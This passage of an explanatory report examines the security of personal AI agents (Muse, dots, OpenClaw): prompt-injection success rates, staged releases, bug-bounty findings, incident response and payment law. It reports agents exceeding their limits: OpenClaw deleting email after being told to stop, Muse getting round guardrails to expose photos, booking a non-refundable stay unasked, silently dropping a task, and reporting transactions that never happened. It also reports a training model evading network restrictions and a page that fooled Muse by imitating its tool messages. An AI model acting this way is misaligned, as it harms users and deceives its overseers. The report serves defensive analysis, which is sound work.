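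### What a 1% success rate means after many attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

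Cutting the attack success rate from 1% to 0.2% is a real improvement, but an attacker who relies on luck can offset it by sending about five times as many messages. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Anthropic described the 1% rate it reported against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

Repeated attacks succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate would rise from 4.7% to 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The real figures are lower partly because some situations are much harder to attack than others. At the extreme, a 1% success rate could mean that every attack works in one situation out of 100 and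 none works in the others. Making 100 attempts in each situation would then still succeed in only 1% of them.

The formula also omits what attackers and defenders learn from earlier attempts. The rewritten bill got past PIGuard where the fixed version had failed, and a company that notices forty strange emails from one sender can block further emails from that sender.

Resistance to attack also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it controlled a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's added safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. An assistant that books through a narrow connector may therefore be much safer than the same model clicking through a restaurant's website, though it can only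 book where a connector exists.

For a product with millions of users, the average number of successful attacks is easier to calculate than the chance of at least one, because the average doesn't require attacks to be independent. If 10 million people use an assistant, each receives one serious attack a year, and 0.2% of attacks succeed, the company should expect an average of 20,000 successful attacks a year. The number of attacks in this example is invented, and not every successful attack does harm, because isolation or an approval prompt may still stop the attacker from getting anything.

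Whether those 20,000 cases are independent affects when they arrive. If they were independent, the company would see about 55 a day and could plan for them. But all the users rely on the same model and filters, so a wording that works on one inbox will probably work on many. The company might see almost nothing for months and then thousands of cases in an afternoon. It could also block that wording for everyone at once if someone reported it in time, which is one reason companies offer bug bounties.

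## Deciding when to release and to whom

Testing before launch cannot reveal everything that will go wrong once an assistant handles real inboxes and money. A company has to decide how much to find out before release, and who will use the assistant while the company learns the rest. If it releases early, users run into faults it might have found itself, but waiting keeps a useful product from people and may let a rival get ahead.

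### Who goes first

| First users | What the company can learn | Who bears the faults |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who downloads the published code | Flaws that outsiders spot in the code, and uses nobody planned for | Everyone who installs it, including people who can't judge the risk |
| Employees | Faults in everyday errands, described by people who know the product | Staff, and the friends and family in their inboxes |
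| Invited outsiders | Where people without inside knowledge get confused | A small group that has agreed to test |
| Subscribers to an expensive plan | How the assistant copes with heavy use and real work | Fewer people, but perhaps their employers and clients too |
| The public in one country | How ordinary people use it, and whether the systems cope | Anyone there who signs up |
| Everyone | Rare faults, and attacks that only pay on a large scale | Everyone |

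These limits restrict only who can use an assistant. An assistant released to a thousand invited testers can still message anyone in their address books, and the buyer who turned up at Matt Robb's house didn't need a Muse account to get his address.

A hypothetical example shows why a company might want a release stage between its own staff and the general public. Suppose a fault makes one task in 100,000 go wrong, each user gives the assistant two tasks a day, and the company needs five days after the first case to fix the fault.

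| Users | Errands a day | Average wait for the first case | Further cases during the five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 employees | 2,000 | 50 days | 0.1 |
| 100,000 subscribers | 200,000 | 12 hours | 10 |
| 2.8 million people | 5.6 million | 26 minutes | 280 |

A month of testing by employees would miss this fault about 55% of the time. The subscribers would probably run into it on the first day, and about ten more of their errands would go wrong before the company fixed it. If the company released the assistant straight to the public, 280 more errands would go wrong before the fix.

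The example assumes that someone reports the first case at once, which is optimistic for a fault that leaks data silently. It also treats faults as accidents that happen at a steady rate, but few attackers would bother to study an assistant with only a thousand users. A smooth small release is therefore weak evidence that the product will withstand attacks once it has enough users to attract them.

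The company can also limit what the assistant may do at first. A read-only Muse could have drafted a reply to Robb's buyer but not sent it. The limit wouldn't have addressed Jason Aten's complaint, which was about what Muse had read. Meta would also have taken longer to discover that Muse applied "allow always" differently from how Robb understood it. Muse and dots both launched able to act, though OpenAI kept background research read-only.

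### OpenClaw's open release

Peter Steinberger put OpenClaw's code online in November 2025 without a staged release. By 2 March 2026, 98 days later, it had 247,000 stars (bookmarks) and 47,700 forks (copies of the code that others can change) on GitHub. These counts don't measure how many people ran the program or what they connected to it, but the growth was remarkable for software that its maintainers were calling dangerous.

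Warnings didn't stop other organisations from building on OpenClaw. The Chinese companies Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it. While China's central government was restricting its use at state agencies and banks, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced measures to build an industry around it.

The maintainers fixed security flaws in OpenClaw as it spread. Published security advisories more than doubled between February and mid-April, and many of the flaws had simple fixes. Open code made that pace possible because anyone who suspected a flaw could check the code. But attackers could also read it, and by February the ClawHavoc campaign had already put hundreds of malicious skills in the add-on registry. Fixes also protect only the owners who install them, and Steinberger had no way to withdraw the early versions from people's computers.

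### Muse before launch

Meta kept its assistant inside the company for months. SiliconANGLE reports that employees used it, under the name Hatch, to operate outside apps and browse the web. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Paul of Reuters that the company had put off a release in April to make the product more secure. He said the extra work allowed Meta to "hit the minimum bar" for releasing it to the public. According to Reuters' *Meta Plans Personalized Agentic AI Assistants for Users*, citing The Information, Meta aimed to finish internal testing by the end of June.

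The delay was probably worth it. Around May, a researcher found a flaw that exposed employees' conversations and access tokens on Muse's test machines, and Meta paid the researcher $300,000. eWEEK explains that the login check trusted any request carrying a certain label, which only software on the same machine was supposed to add. When Meta moved the system to a setup with a second proxy, requests from outside began to carry the label too. If Meta had launched Muse in April and made the same change afterwards, the exposed conversations could have been customers'.

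Engineers found more flaws shortly before the September launch. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, quotes an internal post in which Meta executives described "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes". KVM is the part of Linux that lets one physical server run many virtual machines. In a KVM escape, a program breaks out of its virtual machine and can interact with the server underneath or with other users' machines. According to Koebler's source inside Meta and documents he saw, at least one of the flaws could have let an ordinary Muse user reach data in sensitive internal databases.

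Several of these flaws were in Linux itself, so they weren't specific to Muse. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, identifies one as Januscape, which a researcher had discovered in early July. Widely used isolation software may hold up better on average than a company's own components, as Anthropic found, but Meta's whole design relied on one such program, KVM, to keep users' assistants separate.

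Meta began a hardening effort on 27 August. Its engineers reduced what the agents could reach and restricted the network addresses that Muse's servers could contact. Meta launched Muse 12 days later, on 8 September. The executives later said the hardening work had lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it probably continued after the public had access.

Koebler's source complained of "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch" and said that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. The claim about the engineers is one anonymous person's account of colleagues' opinions. Koebler notes that a security push before a major launch isn't necessarily unusual, and the testing was meant to find such flaws beforehand. The complaint about the deadline is more specific and harder to dismiss. Meta had postponed the launch in April to allow time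 for security work, but if the source is right, in September it rushed that work to meet the launch date.

Meta replied that it was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private. According to Infobae's *Meta corrigió vulnerabilidades halladas en su agente Muse con parches urgentes* (2026), the company also cited extensive internal testing, simulated attacks and its bug bounty, and said the work was continuing. The reply doesn't address the claim that the launch date limited what the engineers could fix.

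### Muse in its first weeks

Employees were still reporting problems in the week of the launch, according to internal posts that Paul saw. In one case, Muse was asked to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it got around its guardrails and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos. Another employee asked it to watch for tickets and other things that sell out fast, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and ignored other errors without saying so. A third employee was delighted with Muse and called it "the third participant" on a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia because it had helped so much with the arrangements. Meta didn't respond to Reuters' questions about the incidents.

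The ticket monitor shows that an unreliable assistant can do harm without breaking any security rule. A user who believes that Muse is watching for tickets stops looking for them herself. Meta could have launched with this fault if Muse clearly notified users whenever monitoring stopped, and the fault would then have done them very little harm. It's harder to see a similar compromise for the photos.

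On 25 September, Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* described a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, including her emails and files. An outside researcher had reported it through the bug bounty. Meta had first rated it SEV-2, the third-highest of five severity levels.

A Meta spokesperson then said the company had miscategorised the flaw and lowered it to SEV-3, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*. To exploit the flaw, an attacker would have to get the user to ask Muse about a link to a malicious page, and the user would then have to choose "allow" on a prompt with a security notice. Meta responded by making such warnings more prominent when it detects a malicious site.

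How much the "allow" step should reduce the rating depends on how many people would refuse. In the study of Claude Code's approval prompts, few testers refused even an obviously dangerous command. Users may heed Muse's warnings more often because they see fewer of them, as the warnings appear only when Meta suspects a site. Meta could instead block every site it suspects, but that would also block some harmless restaurant pages.

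Asianet Newsable also reports that the attack that could make Muse send voice recordings to an attacker's server required malicious software already running on the user's Mac. Meta considered the risk low and said it had fixed the problem. An attacker with that access can do a great deal of damage without Muse, so this case is weaker evidence about the assistant's defences than the first reports suggested.

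### Dots and the model OpenAI held back

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September to a much smaller group. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that the Pro plan, one of the two that included dots, starts at $100 a month. The Indian Express adds that business customers on OpenAI's Enterprise plans, including those in education and healthcare, got a test version, and that dots stumbled a few times in the live demonstrations. A narrow release can still carry high stakes, because one hospital employee who connects a work account may expose more people than a hundred users planning dinners.

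The day before the launch, OpenAI said it would hold back its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. One of its safety executives said the model fell slightly short of the company's standard for keeping to the task and permissions it had been given. This is the most important property in an assistant that has access to someone's card and inbox. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, played down the decision, telling CNBC that the model was "a little bit worse on a few of the evals".

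His phrase "a little bit worse" implies that the older GPT-6 Astra, which dots use, does somewhat better on those tests, but a prospective user can't learn from it how often either model exceeds its instructions. Even so, OpenAI applied the right test and accepted the result at an awkward moment, with a launch event the next day and Muse at the top of the app charts.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and kept the launch date for dots, giving up whatever the model would have added to the product. Meta couldn't do the same with the KVM flaws, because Muse couldn't run without the virtual machines. A company gives up less by being careful when it can replace the part in doubt with an older version than when its whole product depends on that part.

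Dots also probably went on sale while OpenAI had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which summarises a later OpenAI statement in Chinese, reports that the suspension lasted eleven days and followed an incident on 20 September in which a model in training got around its network restrictions. On the day it announced the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue certain kinds of training on their most advanced models.

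OpenAI waited until December to open dots to its $20 plan and to Europe. By then it had two months of experience with real accounts, and it said it had reduced needless requests for permission. That problem would be hard to find in a laboratory, because testers expect to be interrupted.

### Google and Apple

Google announced Gemini Spark almost four months before Meta launched Muse, but limited access by subscription and country and didn't widen it until July. The connections to OpenTable and Instacart also came after the announcement, so Google could observe how the assistant worked in Gmail and Docs before it used other companies' services.

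A slow release limits the harm a new capability can do, but it also delays the protection a safeguard provides. Apple narrowed the Mac permissions available to other companies' assistants, and put the change into a test version of macOS first so it can respond to testers' complaints before most people see it. In the meantime, everyone who stayed on the released version kept the broader permissions.

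### Whether safety makes people delegate more

Good safeguards might speed up adoption, because people hand over more work to an assistant they trust. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love an assistant's help but doesn't trust Muse or dots with his email, bank details or health records. He thinks technology companies rushed these products to market. Lynette Owens, a consumer education expert at TrendLife, would let an assistant compare deals but not pay.

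Others already use these assistants. Chris Franco, who runs a marketing firm in New York, lets Muse and another assistant search his Gmail for receipts. Within ten minutes he had found several subscriptions he wasn't using. He thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, though he gives his assistants strict instructions and watches what they do. Matt Fredrikson, the founder of the security company Gray Swan, also gives his agents a fair amount of freedom, but he monitors them with tools his company builds, which most users don't have.

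A reporter chose these people to interview, so their answers can't show how common each attitude is. The Oppenheimer survey gives a rough idea, with only 8% of Americans saying they would trust Meta with their passwords. Muse could still have reached the top of the charts without persuading anyone who distrusts Meta, because 8% of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States is more than 20 million people. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimates that people downloaded Muse about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks.

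The argument also concerns what people do after they install the app. Someone can download Muse and connect only Spotify. Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps after his buyer's visit, which is some evidence that safety failures lead people to delegate less, but his download still counts in the total.

A company could test the idea during a staged release by giving a new safeguard to half of its new users, chosen at random, and comparing which accounts each half connects and how many are still connected a month later. This would measure only whether people feel safer. A picture of a padlock might raise the numbers as much as a real improvement, so the company would have to test separately whether the safeguard stops attacks.

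### What delay costs when rivals don't wait

OpenAI's statement of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, sets out protections from training to public release. According to IT之家, the company acknowledges that requiring stronger evidence of safe behaviour throughout training slows its releases, but says that this gives it more confidence in proceeding safely. The requirement applies to new models, so it delays an assistant only when the assistant needs a new model.

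If caution takes time, a company that skips it can reach customers first. Microsoft's behaviour suggests that this incentive is strong. In February 2026 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described OpenClaw as a security risk resembling a virus. By May, Microsoft was testing ClawPilot, a desktop product based on OpenClaw, in an internal project called Lobster. The company evidently thought the idea was too important to ignore, though it may still have been worried about the risks. Internal testing is the most cautious kind of release, and Microsoft may have added the controls that Nadella found lacking.

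One company's shortcuts can also lead another to lower its standards. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause in OpenAI's safety framework that allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company might need such a clause to avoid falling behind for no benefit, since its own caution doesn't protect anyone from the rival's product. But if several companies adopt it, each can wait for another to release such a system and then relax its own requirements. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, three weeks after Meta launched Muse, did not follow this pattern of relaxing standards in response to a rival.

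In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and also praised competition for driving progress and giving people choice. Shared standards would appeal to any company held back by its own caution, because its rivals would have to meet them too. They would also appeal to a large company that can meet them more easily than a small one can.

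Investors seem to reward speed. Meta's shares fell 3% to 4% on the day news of the bug-bounty flaw came out, but Asianet Newsable reports that they had risen 13% over that week and were heading for their best month in more than ten years. Many things move a share price, but an executive following Meta's that week would probably not have concluded that the company should have waited.

The releases themselves give the argument less support. OpenClaw appeared first, with the fewest protections, and has by far the most visible following among programmers. But Meta postponed Muse in April, launched it almost ten months after OpenClaw, and still topped the free-app charts. The delay may even have helped, because an early disaster could have driven away the ordinary users Meta wanted. We can't know how many more people an April launch would have attracted. OpenAI more plausibly lost ground, because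 Muse was free for light use while dots cost at least $100 a month on the Pro plan, though that price partly reflected OpenAI's choice of customers. An investment adviser quoted by CBS News thought OpenAI's emphasis on professional users would be a relief to Meta.

Rushing a release also takes up time later. Paul reports that major technical and security incidents at Meta rose 40% in a year, because of a surge in AI-written code and problems with agents, and that the time employees spent dealing with them rose 70%. These figures cover the whole company, so Muse may account for little of the increase. But engineers who are fixing an earlier launch aren't building new features, and a company that counts only the days until release will overlook that lost time.

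### Whether early release finds faults sooner

OpenClaw's hundreds of advisories suggest that it does. The history of Muse is more mixed, because it depends on the kind of fault.

| Fault in Muse | When it came to light | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Login check on test machines | About four months before launch | Outside researcher |
| KVM escapes | Before launch | Meta's engineers, at least in part |
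| iCloud photos, and monitoring that stopped | Around launch week | Employees |
| Malicious page that could open the virtual machine | Reported publicly 17 days after launch | Outside researcher |
| "Allow always" sending out an address | Within weeks of launch | An ordinary user |

Researchers and engineers found the most technical flaws, two of them before the public had the product. Meta could find such flaws without millions of users, as long as skilled people had a reason to look. eWEEK reports that by November the bounty programme had received more than 630 submissions and paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings, an average of just under $19,000 each. Meta expected to spend more than $130 billion this year on chips and other AI infrastructure, so the cost of finding flaws didn't limit the search. But someone still has to read all the submissions, about nine in ten of which are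 invalid, and fix the flaws that the others report.

One $90,000 finding shows how outsiders can help find flaws. A web page imitated the messages that Muse's own browsing tool sends to the model, which got the agent to do things its safeguards should have blocked. Meta says its classifiers now detect the original attack and 100 variations, but an attacker could try more. As eWEEK points out, nobody independent has confirmed Meta's claim, and Meta hasn't said how often the classifiers flag harmless pages.

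Robb's case is different because nothing in the software was broken. Muse did what its permission allowed, but Robb had understood the permission differently. Employees who had helped build Muse would have known what "allow always" covered, and a security researcher wouldn't have been looking for this kind of misunderstanding. But Meta could have found the problem by asking a few hundred invited outsiders to each sell something on Marketplace. It needed people unlike its own staff to try Muse, and it could get them either by releasing early or by choosing testers better.

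OpenClaw failed on Summer Yue's inbox after passing a smaller test, which suggests another gap that a company can close before launch. Testing on large, messy accounts belonging to employees who have backups would catch this sort of failure without putting users' email at risk.

Some faults will still appear only at full scale, such as the one-in-100,000 fault in the invented example, or an attack that nobody would bother to write until there were millions of inboxes to target. Releasing earlier does reveal these sooner. Whether users benefit depends on how many the company exposes at once and how fast it can respond. OpenAI could have switched off dots for its first subscribers in a day, whereas the early owners of OpenClaw had to notice a problem and update the software themselves.

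### What the adoption figures leave out

Popularity is poor evidence that an assistant is safe, or even that its users believe it is. Billions of people use Meta's services every day, and Muse worked in WhatsApp from the start, so a more secure assistant from an unknown company would have struggled to match Muse's 2.8 million downloads in two weeks. OpenClaw lacked that advantage, but many of its early followers were programmers who enjoy trying new tools. They may have installed it on a spare machine, or not at all.

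Most of the 2.8 million people in Sensor Tower's estimate couldn't have been ignoring these warnings, because the warnings had not yet been published. The estimate covers the first two weeks, up to about 22 September. The bug-bounty flaw became public on the 25th, Aten's and Robb's stories spread at the end of the month, and Koebler's article appeared on 5 October. Reuters had reported the employees' complaints on launch day, but few people look up internal posts before installing a free app.

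Users can't see how secure an assistant is. They can tell within a week whether it books decent restaurants, but not whether its virtual machine would withstand an attack. Until something goes wrong, an assistant with weak isolation will feel the same to use as one with strong isolation, and may even feel better because it interrupts less. A company that spends five months on protection therefore gets little credit from customers unless it finds a way to show them the difference.

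A company can publish the flaws it has fixed, but this may make it look less safe than a company that publishes nothing, because critics can count and quote what is published. OpenClaw's many advisories and Meta's list of rewarded findings, for example, give critics plenty to quote. Buyers comparing products would learn more from how quickly each company fixed its flaws, and from the results of outsiders who attacked all the products in the same way.

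## Dealing with harm after release

No launch process finds every fault, so some will reach users. Suppose an assistant has booked a user's Friday dinner through a fake restaurant site, paid the $60 deposit to a fraudster and given him the host's home address. Someone has to notice the fraud, stop the assistant, cut off its access and work out what it did. The user can then try to recover her money, undo any other damage and warn the people affected.

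### Noticing the problem

A user may not notice an attack that ends with a confirmed booking until six people arrive at an address with no restaurant. Payments are easier to spot because they appear on a bank statement, while the addresses an assistant has given away do not. Under Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), which cover the Link wallet that Muse uses, an assistant's purchases carry a label such as "LNKAGNT" followed by the merchant's name.

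Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* draws on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees about Muse's unwanted behaviour. One employee did not know that Muse had access to her Signal messages until it reminded her to answer her sister. Muse sent another employee two bank balances along with his usual updates on fishing weather. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared the balances were someone else's.

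Meta said many of these messages were hallucinations. Reuters couldn't establish whether the balances were real. If they were, Meta would have to find and warn the person whose account had leaked, but if Muse invented them, there is nobody to warn. The employee who received the message can't tell whether the balances are real, so Meta needs records that show where the numbers came from.

### Paying outsiders to find flaws

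Researchers can also report a flaw to the company before it harms any user. Meta opened its Muse bug bounty to everyone on launch day. It offers up to $300,000 for a valid report and, according to Sheasha, up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. A large reward seems reasonable even for an attack on a single inbox, because the same attack would probably work on many others.

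In November Meta disclosed several of the findings it had rewarded. According to eWEEK, it paid $90,000 for a way around the filter that hides one-time login codes in a user's emails. An attacker who got those codes through Muse might be able to sign in to the user's other accounts. Meta paid $50,000 for a flaw that a malicious Android app could exploit, but only $1,000 for one that required access to the user's Mac, presumably because someone with that access can already do a lot of harm.

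TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* describes separate research showing that an attacker could have read and altered a user's stored conversations and memories. Meta fixed the flaw before publication, and there is no known abuse of it.

OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* also covers outside text that takes over a user's agent or steals data, as well as safety problems that aren't conventional security flaws. Under its rules, an injection attack should work reliably. This keeps reviewers from spending time on flukes, but an attack that works once in a hundred tries can still hurt many people if someone sends it to a million inboxes.

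Bounties are much less likely to uncover misunderstandings like Matt Robb's.

### Stopping the assistant and withdrawing its access

A stop button should halt the software that runs the assistant's tools, because a message asking the model to stop may not be enough. Summer Yue found that OpenClaw kept deleting her email after she told it to stop. A company that runs the assistant in the cloud can also switch off a single feature for everyone. eWEEK reports that Meta paused Muse's sharing feature after sensitive conversations became publicly discoverable.

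The user then has to revoke the assistant's access. Meta lets users disconnect a service at any time. If the assistant held a real password or token that an attacker may have copied, the user should also change the password or cancel the token at the service itself. This is less urgent if the assistant held only surrogate credentials, as long as the store that holds the real ones hasn't been compromised. Meta didn't disclose whether it had revoked the access tokens that an authentication flaw exposed on Muse's test machines.

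Disconnecting an assistant from Link stops new purchases through the wallet, but Stripe lists several things it may leave in place:

- payments the user has already approved, including recurring ones;
- personal and financial data that the assistant has already received;
- the connection between Link and the user's bank accounts.

An assistant that the user runs herself, such as OpenClaw, can receive a credential that lets it read her financial data for up to a year unless she revokes it. If she stops using the assistant but forgets to revoke the credential, she leaves a working credential on her computer.

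Permissions that expire automatically would help with this. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can limit a Muse permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. If permission to use the booking site ended after Friday's dinner, a faulty assistant couldn't use the site the following week. The user would have to grant permission again for her next dinner, which seems a small inconvenience.

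### Working out what happened

Meta promises a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do. For the dinner booking, a useful log would show which web page the assistant read, what it entered in each field of the form, what the user approved and where the money went. An entry that said only "Booked restaurant" wouldn't show that the assistant had disclosed the address.

Software outside the model should write the log of the assistant's actions, because the model's own account may be unreliable. Jason Aten couldn't rely on Muse's account of what it had read, and Reuters reports that Muse told some employees about transactions that had never occurred. The log should also be one that attackers can't edit. An attacker who can rewrite the conversation history could insert a false record of the user asking for a payment.

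Even an accurate log covers only what the software recorded, so it can prove that the assistant sent an address to a website but not who read it there. Detailed logs can also contain private messages that an attacker would want to steal. A company can reduce that risk by recording that the assistant read a group chat without copying the chat into the log, though an investigator would then have less evidence.

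Users who want to wipe the assistant's memory should save the evidence first. Link asks people who request refunds for receipts and chat logs or screenshots from their assistant. Link can't see the order details itself, and the assistant may have used a different email address at checkout.

Once she has the evidence, the user should delete anything the attacker planted, such as a note that deposits always go to a certain account. Meta says users can tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned. That could stop Muse from using her address again, but it can't remove it from the fraudster's records.

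### What can be reversed

| What the assistant did | What the user can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Booked the wrong table | Cancel before the deadline | The table she wanted may be gone |
| Paid a deposit to a real restaurant | Ask for a refund | The restaurant may keep the money under its cancellation rules |
| Paid a deposit to a fake restaurant | Report fraud and dispute the payment | She may lose $60, and the refund takes time |
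| Told the guests the wrong time | Send a correction | Someone may not see it |
| Gave a stranger the host's address | Warn the host and ask the recipient to delete it | The stranger still knows where the host lives |

These differences affect how quickly the user has to act. She should start with the booking and the guests, because a cancellation deadline might pass within the hour. Link accepts refund requests for up to 120 days, so the deposit can wait until she has warned everyone. If the fraudster might use the address, she should warn the host before doing anything else.

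A company can make more actions reversible by having its assistant choose restaurants with free cancellation, or hold a message for a minute before sending it. Such measures delay or restrict every errand, including the great majority that go well. They are easiest to justify where the user would have no remedy afterwards. According to Reuters, one Meta employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Requiring Muse to ask before any non-refundable booking would interrupt few errands.

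### Telling people who never signed up

The user's friends can't see the assistant's log or revoke its access to their messages. If the assistant leaks the group chat, they may not know that it was reading their messages. The Meta employee's sister, for example, wrote to one person on an encrypted service, and an assistant she hadn't chosen read the message.

Reuters worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit, to see whether this could happen to others. On an Android phone, Muse read Signal messages through its permission to see notifications. On a Mac, it read them through screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools. The same requests failed on an iPhone. Meta's spokesperson replied that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant.

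Meredith Whittaker of Signal wants operating systems to let apps mark themselves as off-limits to AI agents, and to enforce the restriction. This would protect the sister even if she didn't know which of her contacts use Muse. But it would also prevent an assistant from finding the time of a dinner planned on Signal, even if all six friends wanted the assistant to find it.

In the EU and UK, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally requires a company to report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. These duties cover guests as well as the account holder. US state laws also require notification, but they usually cover only listed kinds of data, such as bank details combined with a password, so a leaked dinner conversation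 may not count.

The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so a user probably has no duties under it when she arranges a dinner. The company that supplies the assistant doesn't get that exemption. A guest could therefore ask the company for his data, or for compensation if a breach of the rules harmed him. The company's responsibility for messages on a virtual machine that the user controls is less clear and seems untested in court.

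### Getting the deposit back through Link

Under Stripe's terms, connecting an assistant to Link counts as permission for its purchases. The user is responsible for them "as if you had taken the action yourself", even when the assistant makes things up or departs from their instructions. The exception is a technical failure by Stripe. The terms also exclude these purchases from Link's own protection against unauthorised transactions.

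Link's refund policy is somewhat more generous. Link may refund up to $500 per transaction if the user has already tried the merchant.

| What went wrong | Link's policy | What the user can expect |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant paid without the user's face or fingerprint approval | May refund | A fair chance of recovering the $60 |
| Link charged her after she disconnected the assistant | May refund | A fair chance of recovering the $60 |
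| An attacker led the assistant to a fake restaurant, and she approved the payment | May review it as fraud, but also holds her responsible for what the assistant buys | Uncertain |
| The assistant chose the wrong restaurant, and she approved the amount | Refers her to the company that runs the assistant | Depends on that company and the restaurant |
| She misunderstood what she had approved | Treats the purchase as hers | Probably nothing, unless the restaurant agrees |

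In the fourth row's case, the companies can refer the user from one to the next until responsibility comes back to her. The restaurant did nothing wrong, so it refers her to Link, which refers her to Meta. According to Reuters, Meta's terms hold users responsible for Muse's actions. Meta could still choose to compensate her, but she can't count on it.

Purchase protection fills little of this gap. Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026) describes insurance for eligible goods and digital subscriptions that US residents buy. Muse purchases have their own coverage terms, but the benefits Meta advertises suit shipped goods, so a restaurant deposit probably doesn't qualify. Link's general refund guarantee excludes professional services, used goods and personalised items, among other things (*What’s not covered for refund guarantee protection?*).

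The insurance also ends when the user deletes her Link account, except for claims she has already made. A user who closes the account after a bad purchase could lose coverage for earlier purchases. She would do better to disconnect the assistant, make any claims and then close the account.

### Payment law and card rules

Consumers have some payment rights that the terms can't take away. In the United States, a cardholder is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised credit card use. But the law defines unauthorised use as use by another person who lacks actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. A user who connects her card to an assistant has arguably given it apparent authority, even for a payment she didn't want.

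The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, generally doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the means of access, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. Both laws refer to a "person", and software isn't one. A court might treat the assistant as the user's tool and the payment as her own, or it might decide that the attacker made the payment through the assistant, which could shift most of the loss to the bank. The question seems untested.

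In the EU and UK, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank or card company must normally refund an unauthorised payment. The consumer loses at most €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK, unless she was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud. Many online payments also require a strong identity check tied to the amount and the payee. A user who used her fingerprint to confirm a $60 payment to the fake restaurant has probably authorised it, even though she was deceived. It is harder to decide whether a user authorised a payment if her assistant made it under a standing rule but exceeded that rule.

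The user may have a better claim against the fake restaurant than against the assistant's provider. Her bank can reclaim money through Visa's and Mastercard's chargeback schemes if, for example, the merchant never provided the service. American law also lets credit card holders dispute such charges. In the UK, the credit card company shares the merchant's liability for many purchases priced between £100 and £30,000. These rules help little if the restaurant is real and the assistant booked the wrong date.

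With Link, Stripe sometimes creates a separate payment method, pays the merchant with it and then charges the user's own card. The user doesn't receive her card's usual benefits on that purchase. Her card company may also argue that it paid Stripe, not the merchant, which could weaken her rights against the card company. It is uncertain how courts would apply the older card laws to this arrangement.

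Consumers in the EU and UK can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so they could undo many of an assistant's shopping mistakes. But the rule excludes hotel rooms, restaurant meals and leisure services booked for a particular date, so it doesn't cover several of the errands that companies advertise most. American consumers have no general right to cancel an online purchase.

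### Promises and damage

Muse can also commit its user to a deal. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. Under Stripe's terms, the user agrees that her assistant is such an agent and that its transactions bind her. But under the federal E-Sign Act, the agent's action must be legally attributable to the person it binds. These laws date from around 2000, when automated ordering systems followed fixed rules. They don't resolve what happens when a model misreads its instructions and offers a discount.

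Under the law of agency, which covers people who act for others, an employer may have to honour a deal that an employee had no permission to make, if the employer had led the buyer to think the employee had permission. American and English law don't treat software as a legal person, so a court would probably see the assistant as a tool the seller used. The seller may still have to honour a deal the assistant makes. If Muse writes from a seller's own Marketplace account and accepts $300 for a bed, the buyer has good reason to think the seller agreed.

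A court may refuse to enforce a contract that contains an obvious mistake the buyer knew about, such as a price of $3 instead of $300. The outcome could vary between EU countries, which have their own contract laws. European and British courts can also disregard unfair terms in consumer contracts, and a term that makes the user pay for every error by the assistant might be one. No court seems to have applied these rules to a personal assistant.

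A new EU product liability law covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Consumers can claim for injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data without proving that the company was careless, but they must still show a defect. A wiped inbox might qualify if the user can't restore it, though a lost deposit or disclosed address generally wouldn't by itself. The law excludes free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity, which could leave an OpenClaw owner without this claim. Britain's older law was written for physical goods, and it is unclear how it applies to software.

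### What governments have done

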